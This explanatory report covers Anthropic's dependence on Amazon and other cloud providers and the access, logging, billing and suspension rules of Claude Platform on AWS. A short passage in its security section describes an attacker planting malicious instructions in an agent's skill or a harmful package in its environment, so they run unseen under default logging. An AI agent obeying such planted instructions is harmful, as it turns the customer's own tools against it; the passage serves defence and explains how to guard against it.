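# AI labs' dependence on cloud providers: oversight, security and market power

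## What an AI lab gets from a cloud provider

An AI lab is a company that trains its own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Examples include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of specialised chips at once. Serving it, which means computing answers to customers' requests, uses additional chips for as long as the model is on sale. Labs rent much of this equipment from cloud providers, companies that sell computing and related services from their own data centres. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

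A cloud provider can supply machines to a lab, sell the lab's models to its own customers, own part of the lab, and compete with it by offering models of its own. Amazon does all four with Anthropic. Since May 2026, a business has also been able to use its AWS account, which groups its AWS resources, permissions, logs and charges, to sign in to and pay for the developer platform that Anthropic itself runs.

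### Amazon and Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic became an AWS customer in 2021, but Google invested in it before Amazon did. In early 2023 Google put in $300 million for a reported 10 percent stake and became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", according to Meyer's *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF* (2023). That April, AWS added Claude to Amazon Bedrock, its service for using models from several labs.

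The larger deal, with Amazon, came in September 2023 and combined investment, supply and sales. Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider, planned to run most of its workloads there, and agreed to train future models on Amazon's own AI chips. It also made a long-term commitment to offer those models through Bedrock. Amazon paid in instalments, and Day and Metz (2024) reported the last of them in March 2024 in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*.

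Amazon followed with a second $4 billion on 22 November 2024 (ABC News, *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic*, 2024). This time Anthropic also made AWS its primary training partner. Its engineers were by then writing low-level code for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Anthropic said they worked closely with the Amazon team that designs it. The two companies also launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude.

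On 20 April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic signed the agreement that now governs most of their relationship. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity (Anthropic, 2026). The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, and 5 gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon invested another $5 billion at once and offered up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones. By that day, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than seven times as much with AWS over the following decade.

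The April announcement also included plans for Claude Platform on AWS, which lets customers sign in to Anthropic's own platform through AWS and pay for it on their AWS bill. AWS made it generally available on 11 May (AWS, 2026).

### Supplier, sales channel, investor, competitor

Anthropic needs the supplier most urgently. When it announced the April agreement, it conceded that growth had strained its infrastructure and worsened reliability and performance for some subscribers at peak hours. A lab in that position can't serve new customers until it gets more machines, so the supplier's construction schedule limits the lab's sales. The lab is also tied to the supplier by its code, since code written at the lowest level for Trainium must be rewritten to run on another maker's chips. Anthropic partly reduces this dependence by spreading its work over several kinds of chip and by also renting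 from Google and Microsoft. Amazon gets detailed feedback from frontier training runs on how to design the next Trainium, which it would struggle to buy elsewhere.

AWS gives Anthropic a sales channel to companies that already have a contract with AWS, have approved it in their security reviews and pay it every month. Over 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS. Many large companies have also signed a spending commitment, a contract to pay AWS a stated amount whether or not they use the computing. Anthropic advertises in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that Claude charges count in full towards this commitment, so a manager with an unspent commitment can buy Claude with money the company already owes. Anthropic also sells through Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and the three clouds together accounted for nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026.

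Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a large interest in the company's success but very little formal say in its decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of an April filing, the stake consisted of non-voting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mint's *Explained* reported, based on that filing, that Amazon's shares carry no votes and that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer.

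The size of Amazon's stake is less certain. International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Falls as AI Sell-Off Hits Anthropic's Biggest Backer*, which carries a disclosure that it was produced with Claude's help, put the stake at 14.7 percent after the shares began trading in November, making Amazon the largest shareholder. The stake would rise to 23.8 percent if all the notes became shares. Mint had reported a cap of 12 percent. The discrepancy matters for Amazon's profits, but it hardly affects control if the shares carry no votes.

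Amazon also sells its own AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that the big cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the warning isn't evidence that Amazon has done any of this. But the conflict of interest is real, because Amazon would gain if a customer switched from Claude to one of its own models, and it runs both the catalogue in which the customer chooses and some of the machines Claude depends on. Amazon also has reasons not to favour its own models, since doing so would damage its investment in Anthropic and it has built Claude into products such as Kiro and Amazon Connect.

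### Three routes to Claude

A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock, or through Claude Platform on AWS. Both AWS routes rely on Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls what each person or program may do in a customer's AWS account, and work with CloudTrail, which records who made each request and when. The routes differ in who operates the service and who acts as data processor, the party that handles prompts and outputs on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, is the source for most of the division of work shown in the table below.

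| Route | Who runs the model | Who processes the data | Who controls access | Who bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, through its own accounts and keys | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, applying IAM rules that the customer writes | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS, applying IAM rules that the customer writes; Anthropic sets the usage limits | AWS, through its marketplace for other companies' products |

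The two AWS routes look alike to an employee signing in, but they handle the customer's data very differently. With Bedrock, prompts stay inside AWS's infrastructure, and AWS promises not to share them with Anthropic or anyone else. With Claude Platform on AWS, the customer authorises AWS to transfer its content to Anthropic, which processes it wherever Anthropic chooses. The customer also accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, and tells Anthropic its name, country and intended use.

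In exchange, the customer gets new models, and most new features, on the same day as on Anthropic's direct service, whereas Bedrock follows AWS's release schedule. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need certain US government security certifications or want AWS as their only data processor.

In the table, "Runs the model" refers to the company that operates the service, which may not own the hardware. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, so a prompt sent directly to Anthropic, without an AWS account, may still run on a machine Amazon owns. AWS says that Claude Platform on AWS processes data outside its security boundary. This describes whose systems and contracts cover the data, and the computing may still happen in an Amazon building.

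Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that customers can run Claude through Bedrock inside their own data centres. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment.

To answer a prompt, a computer must have the model's weights loaded, which are the trained numbers that make up the model. The new service therefore places Claude's weights in buildings that belong to neither Anthropic nor Amazon. This matters for security because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Amazon states that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, which suggests that the lab can still impose conditions on its largest supplier. In the same announcement, AWS offered a preview of a Bedrock version of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's system for running Claude on long tasks.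 Until then, AWS customers could get that system only on the platform Anthropic operates.

### Four kinds of oversight

Companies advertise AWS access to Claude by emphasizing permissions, audit trails and governance. Most of these features help a customer oversee its own staff. A bank can use IAM to give one department access to Claude and deny it to another, and it can use CloudTrail to see which employee sent requests. This is the "full visibility" that AWS promises the customer's security team. The customer configures the logging in its own account, and Anthropic says that turning it on gives neither AWS nor Anthropic any access to content beyond what billing and running the service require. These controls help an employer deal with a careless or dishonest employee, but they don't stop an employer that intends to misuse the model.

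A cloud provider monitors its customers to find out whether a thief has taken over an account, whether the bills will be paid, and whether a customer is breaking the provider's rules. How much it can learn depends on which service the customer uses. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS processes identity and billing information, while Anthropic processes the prompts and answers. On Bedrock, AWS also processes the prompts and answers, so it is the company in a position to examine them.

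The lab has its own reasons to look for misuse, such as attempts to build weapons or break into computer networks. Anthropic uses automated classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests, along with other monitoring. In its share filing, it said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing, according to NDTV Profit's summary, that such safeguards can fail and that identity checks on customers vary with the channel they buy through.

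On Bedrock, Anthropic does not keep prompts or outputs and AWS does not pass them on, so Anthropic can't go back through a customer's conversations to look for an attack. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the prompts itself and applies the same retention policy as on its direct service, although a customer can ask Anthropic to retain no data. The choice between these two products, both available in the AWS console, therefore determines which company is in a position to monitor for misuse.

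By contrast, a regulator, a government testing institute or an independent evaluator wants to know how the lab trains its models, what its safety tests found and why it decided to release them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. These evaluators' access comes from the lab and does not depend on how customers buy Claude.

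An AWS login for Claude does not let AWS supervise how Anthropic trains or tests its models. On Claude Platform on AWS, IAM rules control a customer's actions, such as sending a prompt or uploading a file, and CloudTrail records those actions. A customer's IAM rules and logs do not cover Anthropic's training runs or safety tests.

AWS comes closer to Anthropic's internal work as a supplier. The 2023 agreement covered computing for safety research as well as for new models, and Amazon says engineers from the two companies talk about chips almost daily. But a supplier can host computations and tune chips without examining the results or judging whether a model is safe to release. When announcing their 2023, 2024 and 2026 deals, neither company mentioned any right for Amazon to inspect Anthropic's safety tests or hold back a model's release.

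## Who can use Claude Platform on AWS

A customer of Claude Platform on AWS uses its AWS account to choose which employees and programs may send requests to Claude. AWS enforces those choices at a gateway, which checks each request before passing it to Anthropic. Anthropic then runs the model and applies its own limits.

### The path of a request

Suppose a bank writes a program that uses Claude to summarise contracts. The program sends each request to the gateway in one AWS region, a group of Amazon data centres in one part of the world. The request names a workspace, a division of the bank's Claude organisation with its own files, usage figures and quotas. Every workspace belongs to one region, and the bank can reach it only through that region's gateway.

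The program also has to prove its identity, and Anthropic offers two ways to do this. The main one is Signature Version 4 (SigV4), which AWS also uses for its own services. The program uses secret AWS credentials to compute a signature for each request, then sends the signature without the secret. The alternative is an API key, a string of characters that the program includes in every request. An API key is easier to set up, but anyone who obtains it can use it.

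Once the gateway has verified the signature or key, it applies the bank's IAM rules. Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* lists every operation available through the gateway and the permission each one requires. For example, sending a prompt requires `CreateInference`, and uploading a file requires `CreateFile`. The gateway rejects any operation that isn't on the list.

If the program has the right permission, the gateway requests an identity token, a short signed statement of who is calling, from AWS's Security Token Service. The request is in the program's name, so the program also needs permission to obtain a token. The gateway then forwards the prompt and the token to Anthropic. Anthropic can verify AWS's signature on the token, so it doesn't need to issue the bank's program a separate password.

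For any of this to work, the bank must first switch on outbound web identity federation, an AWS feature. Federation means that one organisation accepts another's statement about who a user is. AWS both issues and checks the credentials for its own services, but Anthropic operates this one, so AWS has to vouch for the bank's program to an outside company. The feature is off by default. The sign-up process for Claude Platform on AWS tries to turn it on, and an administrator can also do so with a single command.

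The setting applies to the whole AWS account, so the bank still has to limit who can obtain identity tokens and where they can use them. AWS's ready-made policy for sending prompts lets callers obtain only tokens addressed to Anthropic. Anthropic adds that the ready-made policies grant this permission only when the gateway requests the token. An employee therefore can't use this permission to get a token for another outside service.

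Prompts pass through AWS's gateway on their way to Anthropic, and the two companies describe their data-handling roles differently. Anthropic says that it is the data processor for prompts and answers and that AWS processes billing and identity information. In its user guide, AWS calls both companies independent data processors but doesn't divide the data between them. A customer with strict privacy duties would need to settle in its contracts which company processes which data.

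### An analyst with access to one workspace

The bank might keep two workspaces, A for published company reports and B for confidential merger documents. It wants an analyst to use Claude in A only. An administrator could attach this policy to the analyst's role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on while working:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
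      "Sid": "PromptsInWorkspaceA",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "aws-external-anthropic:CreateInference",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:aws-external-anthropic:eu-central-1:111122223333:workspace/wrkspc_A"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "IdentityTokens",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["sts:GetWebIdentityToken", "sts:TagGetWebIdentityToken"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The string after `Resource` identifies workspace A by its region (here Frankfurt), the bank's account number and the workspace's ID. The second statement lets the gateway obtain an identity token in the analyst's name and attach tags to it. A real policy should also restrict those tokens to Anthropic, as AWS's ready-made policies do.

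If the analyst has no other permissions, this policy has the following results:

| What the analyst tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a signed prompt in workspace A | Anthropic runs the model | The policy allows `CreateInference` in A |
| Send the same prompt in workspace B | The gateway refuses | No rule allows anything in B |
| Submit a batch of prompts in workspace A | The gateway refuses | Batches need `CreateBatchInference` |
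| Upload a file to workspace A | The gateway refuses | Uploads need `CreateFile` |
| Send a prompt in workspace A with an API key | The gateway refuses | API keys also need `CallWithBearerToken` |

IAM, AWS's access-control system, refuses any request that no rule allows, and Anthropic never receives the refused requests. An analyst's policy therefore doesn't have to mention workspace B to keep the analyst out of it. But IAM combines the permissions from all of a person's policies, so a broader policy could still let the analyst in. An administrator can prevent this by explicitly denying access to B, since a denial overrides any permission.

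Small omissions in an access policy can have unexpected effects. AWS's *IAM policies* warns that single prompts and batches must be blocked separately, so an administrator who wants to block all use of the model has to deny both. Anthropic's example policy for a single workspace leaves out the token permissions, although its main guide requires them for every caller. If a bank copied the example into an otherwise empty role, every request would fail with an error naming the missing permission.

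The permissions depend on the operation and the workspace, so an analyst with `CreateInference`, the permission to send prompts, could ask for a summary of a contract or for help breaking into a computer network. Anthropic has to catch the harmful request with its own safeguards. Anthropic's list also has no separate permission for each model, so these permissions alone can't stop an analyst who may use the cheapest Claude model from using the most capable one.

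### Ending a person's access

When an employee leaves, the bank can delete the person's AWS role or remove the role's Claude permissions, and the gateway will refuse the next request made with that role. IAM also manages membership of the bank's Claude organisation, so the bank doesn't need to remove the person from a separate list at Anthropic.

Short-term API keys fit this arrangement fairly well. They exist for programs that can't sign requests, such as a tool that accepts only a key. A developer generates one from existing AWS credentials, and it lasts at most 12 hours, or less if those credentials expire sooner. Anthropic requires the person or role that generated the key to have the same permissions as someone who signs requests. Removing those permissions should therefore stop the key from working before it expires.

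Long-term keys are harder to control. Sonrai Security's *3 Prerequisites to Adopting Claude Platform on AWS* explains that when someone creates one in the AWS console, AWS creates a new IAM user in the background, gives it a broad ready-made policy and attaches the key to it. By default the key lasts a year and permits nearly every Claude operation in every workspace. If the analyst had created such a key, it would still work after an administrator deleted the analyst's role, because it belongs to the new user. The administrator would also have to find and remove that user.

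Agents raise another problem because they keep working after the request that started them. On Claude Platform on AWS, a session of Claude Managed Agents can run for up to six hours without input from a user, a limit that Anthropic's direct service does not have. To continue after that, the session needs a new user message from someone with permission to update sessions in the workspace.

An agent that the analyst started just before losing access might therefore keep running for several hours unless an administrator archived or deleted the session. The six-hour limit doesn't guarantee that a person checks the agent's work, because a program with the right permission could send the message automatically.

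### What the AWS account does not control

Employees can also work in the Claude Console, a website that Anthropic runs. They open it from the AWS website and need an IAM permission called `AssumeConsole` to do so. AWS issues an identity token, which Anthropic accepts in place of a password.

IAM controls only some of the Console's pages. The file, batch and agent pages send their requests through the gateway, so the usual IAM permissions apply. The pages for usage, costs, rate limits, request logs and spending limits get their data directly from Anthropic, bypassing the IAM checks on individual operations. The workspace management page uses the gateway for everything except spending limits.

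Access to the pages that bypass IAM depends on a person's Console role (Admin or Developer), and Anthropic and AWS disagree about who assigns it. Anthropic says that its account representative assigns the role and that IAM permissions don't determine it. AWS says that the customer can choose the role by adding a condition to the `AssumeConsole` permission. If Anthropic is right, the bank needs Anthropic's help to appoint its Console administrators.

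Anthropic also controls how much a customer can use. It sets rate limits, which cap how much text an organisation can send and receive per minute, and a monthly spending cap. New organisations begin on the lowest tier, Start, and can move up automatically as they build a record of paid invoices. A customer that wants to move up faster has to ask Anthropic, because the button for requesting an increase doesn't work for AWS customers. If a customer reaches its spending cap, its requests fail until the next calendar month unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap, even if the staff making them have permission in IAM.

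Customers choose where the model runs separately from the AWS region, either for each request or for the whole workspace. A workspace in Frankfurt has a gateway there, but the model may run elsewhere. Anthropic offers two options, the whole world and the United States, and the US option costs 10 percent more. If the customer chooses neither, Anthropic may run the request in any data centre it operates worldwide. There is no European option, so the bank in the example can't use this setting to keep its computing in Europe.

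Anthropic recently changed whose data centres it uses for the product. It warned customers in an earlier version of its guide that their data might not stay within AWS and that requests could go to its "primary cloud", which it didn't name. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store content. For older workspaces, it may still do both elsewhere. A customer's older and newer workspaces may therefore depend on different suppliers, even if the customer manages them in the same way.

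The AWS account has no control over any account the customer already has directly with Anthropic. Signing up through AWS always creates a new Claude organisation, and the customer can't convert an existing one or carry over its keys, workspaces and settings. The old organisation keeps working alongside the new one, so a bank that moves to AWS to control access centrally must also close the old organisation or cancel its keys. Otherwise a former employee who has lost AWS access might still use an old key.

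### Whether the AWS controls improve security

Managing Claude through IAM lets a company use controls it already has. Sonrai Security, which advises companies on cloud permissions, sees two main benefits: an administrator can grant individual operations instead of choosing from a few fixed roles, and programs can use credentials that expire within hours. A company can also remove someone's access to Claude and to the rest of its AWS systems in one place.

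Once a company signs up for Claude Platform on AWS, its overly broad AWS permissions extend to Claude as well. Any role with full administrator rights can open Claude, even if the role is unused. Many companies give employees and programs more access than they need and forget to take it away. Sonrai reports that about 92 percent of cloud identities with sensitive permissions hadn't used them in the previous 90 days, and that about 61 percent of all cloud identities were entirely unused. Sonrai has a commercial interest in this problem, and its figures cover cloud systems in general. They don't show how often anyone has misused Claude through a forgotten role, and Sonrai reports no such case.

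AWS's ready-made policies add to the problem because they cover every workspace. The narrowest one that allows sending prompts also lets its holder read files and agents' stored memories across all workspaces. If the bank gave the analyst this policy to save time, the analyst could read material from the merger workspace. The analyst still couldn't see the passwords that agents use to sign in to other services, because Anthropic never returns them once a customer has stored them.

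Someone with a role that can also change agents could do more lasting damage. Sonrai gives the example of inserting malicious instructions into a skill, a set of instructions that agents load for a particular task. An attacker could also add a harmful software package to the environment in which an agent works. The package could then run automatically, without anyone sending the agent a suspicious prompt. The attacker might be an employee or someone who had stolen an employee's credentials.

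Companies can guard against this with a service control policy, an organisation-wide rule that overrides the permissions in individual AWS accounts. The bank could use one to list the roles allowed into its merger workspace. According to Sonrai, the gateway would then block even an administrator with full rights who wasn't on the list. Similar rules can stop staff from creating long-term keys, or block existing long-term keys while still allowing short-term ones.

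These protections work only if the customer sets them up. Claude Platform on AWS is probably safer than direct API keys that nobody tracks for a company with narrow roles and no long-term keys, but it may well be more dangerous for a company with many forgotten administrator roles, at least until the company removes them. Under the Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated on 1 June, the customer is also legally responsible for everything that happens under its account, even if it didn't authorise the activity, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement.

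### Who can suspend a customer

Customers can use Claude Platform on AWS only while AWS keeps their account open and Anthropic continues to serve them. The AWS Marketplace listing, *Claude Platform*, names Anthropic as the seller, but customers accept terms from both companies.

The AWS Customer Agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on giving notice. AWS must reasonably determine that one of several grounds applies, including:

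- a security risk to AWS or anyone else;
- possible fraud or legal liability;
- a serious breach of the agreement;
- an unpaid bill;
- bankruptcy.

AWS may suspend some or all of a customer's services, so a company that falls behind on its data storage bills could lose access to Claude. It would still owe any charges it incurred during the suspension.

Some of these grounds could help AWS stop misuse of Claude. AWS can act against a security risk to "any third party", so it could suspend a customer that used Claude to attack other companies, even if Anthropic hadn't yet noticed. The AWS Service Terms (2026) also allow AWS and Anthropic to share information about a customer's usage with each other. But Anthropic is usually better placed to recognise an attack planned with Claude, because it sees the prompts.

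AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and immediately in some circumstances. One is the end of its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses to provide its services, which could apply if Amazon and Anthropic stopped working together. Another is the need to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". This wording is broad, since a government can make a request without a court order.

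Customers also have less protection if AWS withdraws the product. The Customer Agreement generally promises 12 months' notice before AWS discontinues an important function. But on 11 May 2026, the day the product launched, AWS added a section on Claude Platform on AWS to its Service Terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The section lets AWS change or discontinue the product at any time, with advance notice only "where practicable". The Service Terms take priority where the two documents conflict, so customers probably can't rely on the 12 months' notice.

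According to ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension Without Liability*, Anthropic's Commercial Terms also allow Anthropic itself to cut off access immediately for a range of reasons. In the wording ConductAtlas quotes, these include a customer's violation of Anthropic's usage rules, a legal ban on providing the service, and a material increase in the cost of providing it. Another is that a vendor has stopped supplying something the customer needs to reach Claude. AWS appears to be such a vendor here, since it runs the gateway. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits.

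A customer can reduce its dependence on AWS by keeping a direct Anthropic organisation as a backup, which would also help if the gateway failed. Anthropic lets customers run both at once, and the two use separate pools of computing capacity. But IAM doesn't cover the direct organisation, so the customer would have to manage that organisation's keys separately and cancel them whenever someone left. The backup might not help in a dispute with Anthropic, which runs the model on both routes.

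## What the logs and bills of Claude Platform on AWS record

A bank that uses Claude Platform on AWS can look in three places to see what its staff and programs have done. CloudTrail lists requests that reached AWS's gateway, but by default it leaves out every call to the model. The Claude Console shows how many tokens the requests used. These tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, not the identity tokens that the gateway sends to Anthropic. The monthly AWS bill gives the cost.

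### What CloudTrail logs by default

CloudTrail sorts activity into classes, and two of them matter here. Management events are mostly administrative operations, such as creating a workspace, and CloudTrail logs them automatically. Data events are everyday operations, such as sending a prompt. CloudTrail logs those only if the customer turns them on, and AWS charges for them. Anthropic currently divides the product's operations like this:

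| Logged by default (management events) | Logged only if the customer turns it on (data events) |
|---|---|
| Creating, renaming or archiving a workspace | Sending a prompt or a batch of prompts |
| Reading or changing a vault, which stores the passwords agents use | Uploading, downloading or deleting a file |
| Managing encryption keys and webhooks, which send automatic notices to other systems | Creating or changing an agent, its skills or the environment it works in |
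| Choosing where to export records of agents' work | Running an agent, or reading its stored memory |

AWS's *Monitoring and logging* names only workspaces and vaults as logged by default, so it seems to have fallen behind Anthropic's list.

AWS logs vault operations by default, as management events, because vaults hold credentials. Changing an agent's skill is a data event, which default logging leaves out, although a malicious change could do just as much harm. Sonrai Security points out that tampering with a skill or an agent's environment could therefore go unnoticed in an account with default logging.

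To log data events, an administrator selects the resource type `AWS::AWSExternalAnthropic::Workspace` in CloudTrail. They can log all workspaces or only some, so the bank could log its merger workspace but not the one for published reports. Logging starts when the administrator turns it on, so turning it on after an incident won't recover earlier calls.

AWS also says that CloudTrail doesn't record what a person does in the Claude Console after signing in, and it refers customers to the Console's own audit logs. A Console session can last 12 hours, even if the AWS session that opened it was shorter. AWS's statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's guide, which describes some Console pages as using the AWS gateway, where CloudTrail could capture their requests. Customers therefore can't count on CloudTrail for a complete history of Console activity. Anthropic also offers them its Compliance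 API, which lets a program retrieve a list of activities.

### What a record contains

CloudTrail writes each event as a block of structured text in the JSON format. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* warns that the events in a log file are in no particular order, so an investigator has to sort them by time. These are the main fields in CloudTrail's general format:

| Field | What it holds |
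|---|---|
| `eventTime` | The time of the request |
| `userIdentity` | The AWS user or role that made it |
| `sourceIPAddress`, `userAgent` | The internet address it came from and the software that sent it |
| `eventSource`, `eventName` | The service and the operation |
| `awsRegion`, `resources` | The region and the resource involved, such as a workspace |
| `requestID` | AWS's identifier for the request |
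| `errorCode` | The type of error, if the request failed |
| `requestParameters`, `responseElements` | Selected details of the request and the response |

The last two fields could in principle hold a prompt or an answer, and their contents vary by AWS service. AWS's monitoring guide for Claude Platform on AWS gives no sample record and doesn't state whether prompts appear. The promise that logging gives AWS and Anthropic no extra access to content doesn't establish what the log contains.

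CloudTrail most likely records the request without its text. A customer can easily check this by sending a prompt containing an invented word and then searching the log for it. The check is worth making before the bank logs its merger workspace, because a log containing prompts would need the same protection as the documents.

### A leaked key

Suppose a developer at the bank creates a long-term API key and accidentally publishes it with some code. A thief finds it and makes 200,000 model calls in 48 hours over a weekend, about 70 a minute. On Monday the bank wants to know what happened.

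| Question | CloudTrail, default settings | CloudTrail with data events | Claude Console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the key? | Yes, if the record still exists | Yes, if the record still exists | No |
| Which AWS identity made the calls? | No | Yes, for each call | Yes, as usage totals |
| When was each call? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where did the calls come from? | No | Yes, by internet address | Not among the listed details |
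| Which model, and how many tokens? | No | No token counts | Yes |
| Did the thief download files? | No | Yes | Not from the usage pages |
| What did the thief ask? | No | Probably not | No, for ordinary calls |

The bank may struggle to answer even the first question. AWS keeps a free history of management events for 90 days, but a long-term key lasts a year by default. If the developer created the key in the spring and the thief found it in the autumn, the history would no longer show who created it. AWS will also deliver one ongoing copy of management events to the customer's storage without charging for delivery, but the bank would need to have set this up before the 90 days ran out.

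The Console helps more than it did at launch. According to AWS's launch post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Platform on AWS*, it can break usage down by workspace, AWS identity and time. The bank would see a surge in usage from an unfamiliar user whose name begins with `AeaApiKey-`, which AWS created to hold the key. The Console now also has a Logs page, which was not among the pages Anthropic listed in June 2026. It shows anyone with the Admin role the time, model, workspace, token count and status of each request, but not the prompts or responses. Even with default CloudTrail settings, a bank can therefore reconstruct much of the thief's use of the model.

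The bigger problem is that, with the key's broad default permissions, the thief could also download files and read agents' memories. Both are data events, which default logging doesn't record. The bank might therefore know exactly how much the weekend cost but not whether the thief had copied its merger documents. It could have to assume they were copied and warn its clients.

With data events on, CloudTrail would record each download, including the workspace and the internet address. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers, so logging the 200,000 calls would cost 20 cents, plus storage. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which would add six cents. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a bank to leave data events off, although an organisation with billions of calls would notice the charge.

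Each response from Claude carries an AWS request ID, which CloudTrail indexes and AWS's support staff use, and an Anthropic request ID, which Anthropic's support staff use. Both go to the program that made the call, in this case the thief's. The bank can recover the AWS IDs from CloudTrail if data events were on. Anthropic doesn't list its ID among the details on the Logs page, so the bank may have to identify the calls to Anthropic by time and workspace instead. For its own programs, the bank can avoid this by saving both IDs with every response.

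To learn what the thief asked, the bank would normally have to ask Anthropic, which processed the prompts. If the bank had arranged for Anthropic to retain no data, there might be no record left. The results of batches and agent sessions do stay in the workspace, where an authorised employee can open them, but the leaked key's default permissions also let the thief delete batches and sessions. Deletions are data events, which a default log omits, so the thief could remove the evidence without leaving an entry there.

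### Metering and the monthly bill

Anthropic measures each customer's usage and reports it hourly to AWS Marketplace. AWS then adds the charges to the customer's monthly bill. Customers pay afterwards and hold no prepaid credit.

The bill counts Claude Consumption Units, which cost one cent each. Anthropic prices a customer's tokens in dollars at its standard rates, subtracts any negotiated discount, then converts the result into units. If the thief's calls cost an average of one cent each at standard rates, they would come to $2,000, or 200,000 units. A bank with a 10 percent discount would be billed 180,000 units for the same calls. AWS says discounts reduce the number of units and never the price of a unit, so nobody can calculate token usage from the bill without knowing the discount.

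A company can divide these charges among its departments by tagging workspaces with, for example, the name of a team or application. An administrator must also activate each tag in AWS's billing system, and AWS divides only the charges for usage after activation. AWS says the charges are broken down by model, while Anthropic says they appear as a single combined line in AWS's cost tool and directs customers to the Console for figures by model.

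Tags apply to a whole workspace, so if 50 analysts share one, the bill shows a single total for all of them. The same tags can control access. For example, an IAM rule can allow prompts only in workspaces tagged `Environment=production`. A company that uses tags this way has to restrict who can edit them, or an employee could accidentally open a workspace to the wrong people by changing a tag.

Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, but AWS checks the permissions for each request and so learns the identity making it, the operation and the workspace. AWS needs these details even if the customer has not turned on data events, which only determine whether CloudTrail gives the customer a copy. AWS also learns from the hourly metering how much each customer spends on Claude, which could be valuable because AWS sells competing models.

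### Noticing the problem before Monday

AWS customers usually watch for sudden changes in usage with CloudWatch, a monitoring service that can send an alert when a figure passes a set level. Claude Platform on AWS doesn't publish usage figures for individual workspaces to CloudWatch. A customer can send CloudTrail's data events to CloudWatch and set an alert on the number of calls, but token counts remain with Anthropic. A very long prompt and a very short one would each count as one call.

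Spending limits could also have contained the leak. In June 2026, Anthropic said they were unavailable on this product and told customers to rely on AWS's billing controls. By November, it had added spending limits. An administrator can now set a monthly limit, below Anthropic's own cap, for the whole organisation or for one workspace. Once spending reaches the limit, requests fail until the next month or someone raises the limit.

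The limits can take effect late because spending figures can lag by about two hours, and the customer pays for whatever it uses in the meantime. At 70 calls a minute, the thief could make more than 8,000 more calls before the limit took effect. The bank would also have to choose between limiting each workspace and limiting the whole organisation. A thief whose key works in every workspace could switch to another when one reached its limit, but an organisation-wide limit would also stop the bank's own programs.

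A company could instead write a program that collects usage figures every few minutes and sends its own alerts. For several months, Anthropic and AWS gave conflicting advice about this. Anthropic said in June that programs couldn't retrieve usage and cost reports on this product. The August version of AWS's monitoring guide still recommended Anthropic's Usage and Cost API for this purpose. AWS's longer user guide listed the reports as unavailable and recommended the API in the same paragraph.

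Anthropic's current guide resolves the conflict. The interface AWS recommended is now the "legacy" one and still doesn't work for AWS customers, but the newer Usage and Cost Analytics API does. The bank could use the newer API to automate the check. Anthropic warns that usage data in the Console can take a few minutes to appear after a request, and the API's figures may also lag.

### Tracing a call to a person

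The standard tools identify an AWS user or role, but many employees may share a role. IAM also has no separate permission for each model. The Claude apps gateway, which appeared in July 2026, deals with both problems for people who use Claude Code or the Claude desktop application. A company runs the gateway on its own systems to forward employees' requests to Claude. It is separate from the AWS gateway that checks permissions.

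Help Net Security's *AWS centralizes access, spending, and governance for Claude* confirms that the software works with Claude Platform on AWS as well as Bedrock. Employees sign in with their normal company login and receive a credential that lasts an hour by default. Administrators can choose which models and tools each group may use, and cap spending for the organisation, a group or one person. The software sends usage figures to the company's monitoring system. Anthropic says Claude Code itself can report usage, cost and tool activity, including an event each time a user submits a prompt.

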